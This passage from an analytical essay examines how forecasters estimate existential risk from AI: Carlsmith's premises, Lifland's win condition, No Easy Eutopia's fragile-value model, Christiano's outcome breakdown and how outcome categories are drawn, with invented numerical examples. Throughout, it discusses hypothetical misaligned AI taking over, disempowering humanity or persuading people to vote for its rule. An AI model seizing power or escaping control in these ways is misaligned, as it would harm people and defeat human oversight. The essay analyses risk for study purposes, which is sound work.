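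Rob Bensinger, who works with Soares and edited the post, defended the premise. He thinks human intelligence is a low bar, because evolution never selected our brains for science and most of us can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in our heads. In the board game Go, only about a year passed between the first time a computer beat a human professional and the last time a human beat the best program. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years of study after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Bensinger expects similarly fast progress in science, and he suspects the world already has enough computing power to run AGI.

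These points make it plausible that AI could overtake human scientists quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it would win a conflict. A Go program gets as many moves as its opponent and knows the rules perfectly, while a rogue AI would start in a world where people own the factories and weapons. How much that matters depends on whether thinking alone can produce overwhelming power, the question on which Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most.

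However, Soares's argument doesn't require the first rogue AI to win. If humanity has to fight four rogue AIs and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is 94 per cent, assuming the fights are independent. They probably wouldn't be independent, because people who had just defeated a rogue AI would have learned something about the danger and might prevent later ones.

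The following year, Bensinger wrote MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which gives the premise a disjunctive form. An AI could outperform human scientists by being faster, being better at mathematics or running on more hardware, and any one of these advantages would be enough. For AI to stay at a human level while society adapts, all of them would have to be missing. He adds that there are many bad outcomes for every good one. This argument is weaker, because a count of outcomes doesn't show how likely they are. Most watches in a shop keep time, for example, even though far more arrangements of their parts would fail than work.

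Titotal's point about extinction shows that Soares's model also leaves out futures in which people survive but never manage to use AI "to make things good". Soares lists what has to happen for people to do that, then treats every failure as ruin.

### Lifland's win condition

Lifland, whose figures for Carlsmith's premises came to 30 per cent, thought the premises encouraged readers to underestimate the risk. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they are confident of winning even though the game isn't over. He suggested estimating the chance that humanity reaches such a position as well as the chance of a catastrophe.

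His final goal was a future in which aligned AI systems fill the universe with value and there is almost no chance that anyone will ever create a misaligned system that ruins it. He also described a more modest intermediate position in which the main developers agree to slow down, safe AI systems that fall short of Carlsmith's APS definition help stop anyone from building dangerous ones, and researchers use the safe systems or emulated brains to make rapid progress on alignment.

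Lifland accepted that asking about catastrophe is technically fine, but he thought it misled people in practice. Someone who reads Carlsmith's premises tends to imagine a particular AI system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But the world is safe only if it reaches a state in which nobody releases any system that would. If that state is very hard to reach, some of the premises should get probabilities close to one, which people hesitate to give.

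Lifland offered no experiment to support this, but the gamblers in Bar-Hillel's study made a similar error about events that needed only one of several things to happen. A disaster that any one of many developers could cause is such an event.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of a nearly ideal future is too broad a question for a report on AI that seeks power. To answer it, he would have to estimate the chances of people misusing aligned AI, of a mediocre future with no obvious catastrophe, and of existential disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and he said his report could have made this clearer. Lifland then agreed that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope. He still thought it important to know which states would be stable enough to prevent even the obvious catastrophes,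 which he considered a separate question from whether those states were ideal.

Carlsmith is right about scope. If a natural pandemic wiped out a civilisation that had solved alignment, the civilisation would miss Lifland's final goal, but that would not be evidence about the danger of AI. Subtracting the chance of reaching Lifland's goal from 100 per cent and calling the rest "AI risk" would include the risk of such a pandemic.

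Lifland is right that an estimate of catastrophe by a certain date leaves out whether the danger has passed. Suppose two analysts both give catastrophe by 2070 a probability of 5 per cent. One thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the world will have reached a stable, safe position by then, and the other thinks the chance is 80 per cent. If the unresolved futures have a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe later, the total risks are:

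0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16

0.05 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.08

As these invented numbers show, two people can agree on all of Carlsmith's premises and still differ by a factor of two in their long-run estimates. The narrower win condition, in which the world is secure against AI that disempowers humanity, captures this difference without including misuse or pandemics.

### "No Easy Eutopia"

Lifland's final goal includes fulfilling humanity's potential, which requires much more than security. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard that would be. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, as part of a series on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

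They measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the "best feasible future" is 1. The best feasible future is how things would turn out if they went exceptionally well for humanity, at the 99.99th percentile of all the ways they could go. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future has a value above 0.5, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, has a value above 0.9.

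Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great by that standard, but this is far from obvious. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would surely prefer this future to a coin toss that might kill everyone, which would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this judgement is probably mistaken.

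One argument that good outcomes need many things to go right is that a rich and contented society could make an enormous moral mistake without noticing. Nearly every past society did so, with slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these arrangements as wrong. In the future, the mistake could concern digital minds. If people own such minds and treat them as software, they may wrong billions of beings. If people instead give them full rights, including the vote, digital minds may soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some distinctive worth.

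Population size raises the same difficulty. On the total view in population ethics, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a small population of very happy people could have very little of the value that was possible. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above a threshold and subtract any shortfall, so a vast population of modestly happy people could be a mistake. Often no choice would be safe on every reasonable view.

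They summarise the argument in a model where the value of the future is the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one bad factor can ruin a future that does well on everything else. Forethought's full edition of the series gives an example with six factors, scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

The factors in this model are amounts between 0 and 1, rather than probabilities as in a chain of conditions such as Soares's. Their product is how good the future turns out to be, so a future that is half right on one factor loses only half of the value it would otherwise have.

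To show how rare high scores could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each factor independently at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The score is the product of the factors, so with *N* factors its expected value is 1/2ᴺ. For five factors that is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64, but the score they give for it, 0.48, is from the 99.9th percentile. Using 0.64, a mostly-great future has to score at least 0.32, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures do.

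These figures depend heavily on the range of the factors. If each could vary only between 0.8 and 1, the expected product of five would be about 0.59. The model therefore shows what follows if large moral mistakes are common and unrelated, but the evidence that they are has to come from the examples. It also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative.

### The assumptions about ethics

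A critic could accept that people will make moral mistakes but deny that those mistakes would eliminate most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it implies that many futures are nearly as good as the best one, and "fussy" if it implies that few are. They argue that most plausible views are fussy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with views on which value keeps growing in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A civilisation would also have to use its resources in the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than almost all others, just as a few experiences in a person's life may be far more intense than the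 rest.

Many people find this extreme and think that value has an upper limit. A limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe is probably so large, with so many other civilisations, that humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a curve is nearly a straight line. A common-sense utopia can come close to the limit only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution and is fairly low.

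Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Some views apply the limit to each separately, then subtract the bad from the good. A civilisation spread across all the reachable galaxies could get close to the limit for good things, but if even one part in 10²² of its resources went to something bad, the harm would amount to a star system's worth. On the symmetrical version of the view that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, that would be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

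Other views subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. These views are easygoing, but they oddly imply that a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of bad things would be no better than extinction, and that adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. If such a view has no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future may also make extinction look attractive.

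In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), the forum summary of the essay, OscarD proposed a view that avoids the first problem. It multiplies people's average wellbeing by a factor that grows more and more slowly as the population rises, so one more happy solar system would barely change the total. MacAskill agreed that this works and said the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses.

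The argument also assumes that we can rank any two futures, or call them equally good, and that the ranking obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Some moral views deny that every pair of futures can be compared. If a solar system of happy families and a galaxy of blissful digital minds are too different to rank, it makes no sense to say that the families achieve a tiny fraction of the value. A footnote in Forethought's edition calls the assumption "very substantive" and leaves it for further work.

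Someone who is unsure which view is right must also choose how to compare the views, because they have no common unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and 5 per cent each for eutopia and extinction, with a bold one that has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. If we assume that all views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the bold option is far worse than extinction. If we instead set the scale by comparing the views in pairs, it is far better than the cautious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to have settled which method is right, but they think the more plausible ones give extra weight to fussy views.

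### Aiming at a narrow target

Even if few possible futures are great, people might steer towards one that is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. *No Easy Eutopia* sets this possibility aside and considers only futures in which people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome.

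The sequel considers two ways people could hit the target. They might come to agree on what is good and try to achieve it, or people with different values might trade so that each group gets most of what it wants. The sequel argues that agreement is unlikely to come easily. People with different values already agree about health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied them, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values friendship and achievement will want very different futures. Trade seems more promising, the sequel argues, under the right conditions.

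MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some of the arguments in the sequel, and later settled on between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are expected values, not probabilities of a great future. An expected value of 7 per cent could come from a 7 per cent chance of the best future and otherwise nothing of value, or from the certainty of a future 7 per cent as good as the best.

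Carl Shulman, who also replied to the forum summary, accepted that value might be fragile but argued that if the future depends on a great many factors, fixing one of them still leaves us with a tiny fraction of what was possible. Fixing it might increase the future's value tenfold, but only from a ten-billionth of the maximum to a billionth. He thinks there is much more to gain in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining would lead people to get most things right if nothing disrupts them. In those worlds it is especially important to prevent a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship.

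The model with random factors supports him when there are many factors. Perfecting one factor doubles the expected value, however many there are. With five factors, perfecting four raises the expected value to 50 per cent, but with a hundred factors, perfecting 95 raises it to only 3 per cent. MacAskill replied that his argument works best if there are only a few factors, and that people might improve all of them together.

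Moorhouse, who posts as finm, added that correlation between the factors can raise the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. If the five random factors always have the same score, the expected value rises from about 3 per cent to 17 per cent (1/6), and the share of mostly-great futures rises from 0.6 per cent to about 13 per cent. As with Soares's conditions, treating the factors as independent makes the good outcome look rarer than it is, because a society that reasons well about digital minds may also reason well about population ethics.

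In April 2026 another critic, writing in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, questioned whether people should aim at such a narrow target. The critic accepted that near-best futures are rare, but pointed out that Forethought's own authors expect most attempts to reach them to fail. The critic suggested that it might be better to improve society's institutions and moral reasoning so that it keeps moving towards better conditions, even if it never reaches the best. MacAskill has proposed something similar called "viatopia", a state that leaves humanity well placed to reach a near-best future without deciding in advance what that future looks like. Viatopia also resembles Lifland's win condition, but with a higher standard for winning.

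In the same thread, Moorhouse warned against misreading the scale. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best possible one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has known so far. It scores close to zero only because the best feasible future would be so much larger or better. The claim that 99 per cent of the future's value is at risk therefore doesn't imply that the future might be a wasteland.

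### The gap between the two chains

Adelstein estimated a 2.6 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and an 8 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through misuse. He now works for Forethought, and in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better, Not Just Prevent Extinction* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) he puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. If these figures are compatible, there is roughly a four-fifths chance that the future avoids both kinds of AI disaster but is not near-best.

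The same gap appears whenever one analyst writes a chain for catastrophe and another writes a chain for a good outcome. Suppose the catastrophe chain has a probability of 5 per cent. Suppose also that a good outcome needs five things: AI doesn't seize power, no small group uses it to seize power, people share the wealth it creates, society treats digital minds well, and later generations remain free to correct mistakes. If each has a 70 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the probability of all five is:

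0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The catastrophe (5 per cent) and the good outcome (17 per cent) can't both happen, so together they cover 22 per cent of futures. The other 78 per cent complete neither chain. Starting from the same two chains, an optimist who counts that 78 per cent as good gets a 95 per cent chance of a good future, while a pessimist who counts it as catastrophic gets an 83 per cent chance of catastrophe.

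The probabilities of catastrophe and a good outcome can add up to less than 100 per cent without any mistake, whereas those of disaster and survival can't. This gap can be smaller if the conditions for a good outcome share a cause. If each of the five conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met in half of all worlds and a 50 per cent chance in the other half, the average for each is still 70 per cent. But the probability of a good outcome is then 31 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 64 percentage points. To close the gap completely, with catastrophe still at 5 per cent, each condition would need a conditional probability of about 99 per cent.

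## Do the outcome categories mark real differences?

In the example above, 78 per cent of futures avoided the catastrophe without becoming good. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which futures it covers and what they have in common. The same is true of figures for "catastrophe", "survival" and any other outcome category. Even with accurate probabilities, a model can mislead if its categories group very different futures together.

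### Carving at the joints

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing a subject at its natural joints instead of hacking through it like a clumsy butcher. Philosophers still use this image for categories that follow divisions in the world. Gold is a standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which helps explain the metal's density, colour and resistance to rust, so learning that a ring is gold lets us predict a lot about it. "Things bought on a Tuesday" is also a precise category, but learning that a ring was bought on a Tuesday tells us almost nothing else about it.

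Some categories are useful without following a joint. A weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want, so botanists can't identify weeds by their structure, but gardeners still need the word. "Catastrophe" is partly like "weed", because calling something a catastrophe is a judgement about how bad it is. Philosophers disagree about how many of our categories are like gold and how many are like weeds. A risk model doesn't have to settle that, but its buckets should support the conclusions people draw from them. Four tests help to check this:

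- Coverage: every possible future belongs to exactly one bucket, so the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.
- Value: knowing which bucket a future belongs to tells us a lot about how good it is.
- Causes: the futures in a bucket come about in similar ways, and similar measures would prevent them or bring them about.
- Stability: moving the boundary slightly changes the bucket's probability only slightly.

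The categories "humans are extinct by 2100" and "humans are not extinct by 2100" cover every future without overlap, but each groups together very different outcomes. The first includes extinction by an asteroid and by an engineered virus, which call for different precautions. The second includes futures of very different value, such as a wonderful civilisation and a permanent dictatorship. Adelstein writes in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* that he doesn't expect most of the loss of value to come from AI causing extinction. If he is right, a forecast of extinction alone leaves out most of the expected loss of value.

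### The boundaries in Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires misaligned AI to cause more than $1 trillion of damage. For comparison, he notes that in 2021 dollars Chernobyl cost about $770 billion, while one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion in the United States alone. The threshold therefore falls between two disasters that humanity survived. It applies to the combined damage from all misaligned systems, so a thousand thefts of just over a billion dollars each would count the same as one enormous attack on power grids. These futures have different causes, and total damage is a poor guide to how good the future will be in the long run.

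The threshold isn't stable either, but this matters less than it might seem. Suppose that, given the first three premises, the damage exceeds $1 trillion with Carlsmith's probability of 65 per cent and $10 trillion with an invented probability of 45 per cent. Suppose also that every future in which humanity loses power passes both thresholds. If we raise the threshold to $10 trillion, the disempowerment premise rises from 40 to about 58 per cent, because the same futures now make up a larger share of those that pass:

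0.65 × 0.40 = 0.45 × 0.578 ≈ 0.26

The total risk stays at 5.1 per cent. The branch where the damage premise fails grows from 7.3 to 11.4 per cent of futures, and the branch where disempowerment fails shrinks from 8.1 to 4.0. If an analyst moved the threshold but forgot to revise the next premise, leaving disempowerment at 40 per cent, the total would wrongly fall to 3.6 per cent.

Where the next boundary is drawn, at the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, can change the total probability. Suppose misaligned AI runs most of the world, but a tenth of humanity keeps control of one well-defended region. It is unclear whether AI has then disempowered "nearly all" of humanity. If such arrangements usually collapse, as Carlsmith suspects, few futures stay near the boundary, so it matters little whether the threshold is 90 or 99 per cent of humanity. The category would then mark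 something close to a real difference, because shared power is unstable. If people and misaligned AI can share power indefinitely, the probability depends much more on the exact wording.

Carlsmith also counts only disempowerment that people did not intend. He thinks that sharing power with AI, especially conscious and cooperative AI, may ultimately be right, but he wants humanity to choose it knowingly. Two futures with identical AI governments could therefore fall into different categories, because people chose the government in one and lost control in the other. This boundary separates futures with different causes. Preventing a loss of control is largely a technical and security problem, whereas deciding whether to hand over power is a moral and political one. But some cases are hard to classify, such as a future in which an AI persuades people to vote for its rule.

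It is less clear how well the boundary separates good futures from bad ones. An AI that took power against our wishes might still create a good future if all sufficiently intelligent minds came to share the same good goals. Carlsmith doubts that they would do so just because those goals are right. His example is an AI programmed to lose at chess, which wouldn't come to see that it ought to win just by becoming more intelligent. A future where humans keep control could be terrible, for instance if they mistreated vast numbers of digital minds, but Carlsmith's model would still count it as avoiding the catastrophe.

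The 2070 deadline does badly on most of the tests. A takeover in 2071 would be about as bad as one in 2069 and would probably have the same causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk around that time were 0.2 percentage points a year. Moving the deadline by five years would then change Carlsmith's estimate by one percentage point, or about a fifth of its value. But having a fixed date does make his forecast easier to check.

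### Which futures are still open?

Carlsmith's final premise is that the loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. He follows Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that we create. He treats our potential as depending on the futures open to us, but deliberately doesn't say how. Carlsmith explains in a footnote that Ord suggests our potential could be the value of the best future we can still reach, or the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy.

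It is hard to decide what "open" means. Suppose a totalitarian regime gains permanent control of the world. A superb future is still open in the sense that the regime could create one if it wanted to. Carlsmith compares this to jumping out of a window, which is open to him even though he won't do it. On this reading, an AI takeover might not destroy any of our potential, because the AI could decide to build a paradise.

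Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Before the regime takes over, there is a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100, a 60 per cent chance of one worth 20 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth nothing. Afterwards there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the regime will create the future worth 100, and otherwise the future is worth 1. The expected values are:

0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 22

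0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 1 ≈ 1.1

The expected value has fallen by 95 per cent, but the best open future is still worth 100, so judging by that future alone would show no loss.

We could define an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically lowers the expected value of the future. Carlsmith points out that bad news would then count as a catastrophe. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall drastically although nothing had happened to humanity. We could avoid this by comparing the future after an event with the future that would have followed without it, using the same information for both. The astronomers' news would lower both values, so it wouldn't count. We would still have to decide whose probabilities to use. Carlsmith suggests using those that someone would hold after months of thought, instead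 of those they hold today.

Under this solution, two people could, oddly, agree about everything that happens after a takeover and still disagree about whether the loss is drastic enough to count as existential. The size of the loss depends on how good the future would otherwise have been. Suppose a future run by misaligned AI would be worth 2 per cent of the best feasible one. Someone who expects 50 per cent without a takeover would see a takeover as a 96 per cent loss, while someone who expects 7 per cent, which is within MacAskill's range, would see it as a 71 per cent loss.

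### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes after seeing people misinterpret figures he had given on a podcast. He gave a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover, in which the world comes to be governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care much about helping us. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that the future becomes irreversibly worse in that period.

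These outcomes overlap, so the three figures can't be added. But Christiano gave enough detail to sort the futures into five separate groups:

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| AI doesn't take over, but most people die, for example in a war | 9% |
| Neither happens, but humanity irreversibly damages its future in another way | 15% |
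| None of these | 54% |

The groups are approximate. Christiano set no deadline for the takeover figure, though he thought nearly all the risk fell within the ten years. He also assumed that most people dying without a takeover was about as likely as extinction. His examples of other irreversible damage included a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy.

Christiano could have used the same table to put the risk at 11 per cent (most people die in a takeover), 20 per cent (most people die for any reason), 22 per cent (AI takes over), 31 per cent (either a takeover or mass death) or 46 per cent (any irreversible loss). He also said that his answer to a question like this might be 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another, but the choice of outcome changes the answer more, by a factor of about four rather than two.

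Even these five groups may not describe what happens. One commenter responded with probabilities of 31 per cent for doom, 36 per cent for a fine outcome and 33 per cent for futures that don't fit any of the commenter's categories well. The last group ensures that the forecast covers every outcome, but it doesn't specify how good those futures would be or what would cause them. It does show how much of the forecast depended on having the right categories.

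Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also said that no quantitative model could put a number on the risk.

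The coin flip is close to a figure he gave in 2023, when he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent it. His 22 per cent estimate allowed for such efforts, so the difference between it and the coin flip does not show that his estimate has risen. The clearer change is in the timing. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years. In 2023 he had given the same 15 per cent for a takeover by AI that humans build, but without a calendar deadline. By November he was estimating the risk over just the next year, and *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying it was closer to 10 per cent than to 1.

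News reports often put figures for different outcomes side by side. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists people's "p(doom)" as about 20 per cent for Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", while La Nouvelle Tribune describes Hinton's as the risk of human extinction within thirty years. If Amodei's catastrophes include futures in which people survive, he may think extinction less likely than Hinton does. But the categories can't explain every difference. The same list gives 99.99 per cent for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, more than twice the highest of Christiano's 2023 totals.

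### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates existential outcomes by what humanity permanently loses. In extinction, no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never regain the capacities a viable civilisation needs. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and rich but have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

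Sienicki and Sienicki say that these outcomes can overlap and don't cover every possible future. To make categories that don't overlap, we can start with extinction and then divide the futures with survivors by whether people keep their civilisation's capacities, their influence, both or neither. The probabilities below are invented because the paper gives none.

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
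| Humans are extinct | 2% |
| People survive but permanently lose both capacity and influence | 1% |
| People survive and permanently lose only capacity | 1% |
| People survive and permanently lose only influence | 4% |
| People survive and permanently lose neither | 92% |

If extinction also ends human civilisation and influence, the probability of extinction is 2 per cent, of losing capacity 4 per cent and of losing influence 7 per cent. These add up to 13 per cent, but the probability of at least one of them is only 8 per cent, because the sum counts some futures two or three times.

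Even knowing that an outcome includes extinction may not be enough to judge its value. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as existential because they assume that it would also end humanity's prospects. They say the classification would have to change if human descendants or other successors could fulfil those prospects. Ord's broad definition of "humanity" has the same effect.

The boundaries also depend on permanence, which is hard to establish. A society might spend three centuries in ruins and then recover, so someone living in the second of those centuries couldn't tell whether the collapse was irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a given date doesn't prove recovery is impossible, and neither does a low estimated chance of recovery. To call a collapse permanent, a forecaster needs a reason why people could never rebuild, such as the permanent loss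 of something they would need.

On causes, the three outcomes do less well. Misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers could each contribute to any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore also divide existential outcomes according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe occurs. Let E be any of the three permanent outcomes, C the catastrophe and Q the probability of avoiding E if C occurs. Then:

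P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

If C has a probability of 10 per cent and Q is 70 per cent, existential outcomes that involve a catastrophe have a probability of 3 per cent. If the total is 8 per cent, as in the table, the other 5 points come from futures without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of influence. Stockpiles of food and plans for rebuilding could help only with the 3 per cent. For the rest, people would need institutions that could take back authority from AI systems before it was too late. But the causes of the two groups are not completely separate, because a catastrophe might also lead people to hand power to AI systems faster.

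### One forecast, several headline risks

Two forecasters can agree on the probability of every future and still report very different risks. The invented example below assumes that powerful AI already exists. Its last column uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, with power shared widely | 30% | 0.8 |
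| Aligned AI, with power concentrated in a small group | 25% | 0.2 |
| Misaligned AI that people contain | 25% | 0.6 |
| Misaligned AI that takes over | 20% | 0.05 |

Someone who counts only AI takeover as a failure will put the risk at 20 per cent. Someone who counts all misalignment will put it at 45 per cent, and so will someone who counts every future in which people in general lose power. These two forecasters give the same number, but the takeover futures are the only ones they both count. Someone who counts everything except the first row will put the risk at 70 per cent.

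The choice matters most when people use the headline figure to judge a policy. Suppose a new technique makes AI obey its owners more reliably and prevents half of the takeovers, but the owners keep power for themselves in all those cases. Ten percentage points then move from the last row to the second.

| What counts as the risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 10% |
| Any misaligned AI | 45% | 35% |
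| People in general lose power, to AI or to a small group | 45% | 45% |
| Anything except aligned AI with shared power | 70% | 70% |

The technique halves the risk by the narrowest measure but does not reduce it by two of the other measures. It raises the expected value of the future slightly, from 0.45 to 0.465. A policy that persuaded half of the small groups to share power would raise it to 0.525, but a measure that counted only AI takeover would show no improvement.

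The order of these results depends on the invented values. If a future under a small group were worth 0.02, less than a future under misaligned AI, the obedience technique would make things slightly worse. The four rows also omit some distinctions. A "small group" might be an elected cabinet or a cruel dictator's family, and a future might contain both aligned and misaligned AI systems.

### When coarse buckets are enough

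We could keep dividing these futures until each row described a single history of the world, but nobody could estimate the rows' probabilities. Adding rows can also introduce bias, because people tend to spread probability too evenly across the categories they are given.

Carlsmith says only that his divisions split his main uncertainties into "chunks" that feel roughly right to him. He would welcome more precise premises, but warns that too much precision can artificially narrow the range of scenarios. For example, replacing "high-impact" power-seeking with "AI steals a trillion dollars from banks" would make the premise easier to check but exclude attacks on power grids. He also thinks the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than some of the steps leading to it. People may disagree about what makes an unsafe system "superficially attractive" to deploy,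 but still recognise a world in which humans have lost all power.

A model built for one decision can also leave out differences that don't affect that decision. Christiano said it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, but that the answer made little difference to his priorities. He expected that a world run by AI that doesn't care much about humans would be bad for us, so he had reason to work on preventing a takeover whether or not it would kill everyone. A government deciding how many emergency shelters to build, however, would need to distinguish takeovers that kill people from those that don't.

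Two kinds of future can safely share a bucket if they are equally good, or if none of the options under consideration changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a company can pay for better monitoring that prevents half of the takeovers in the example, and the futures it saves are divided among the other three rows in their existing proportions. The average value of the futures without a takeover stays at 0.55, so the company can calculate the benefit from two buckets, takeover and no takeover:

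0.1 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.05

The same calculation would badly overstate the benefit of the obedience technique. The technique also prevents half of the takeovers, but all those futures move to the row worth only 0.2, so the true gain is 0.015.
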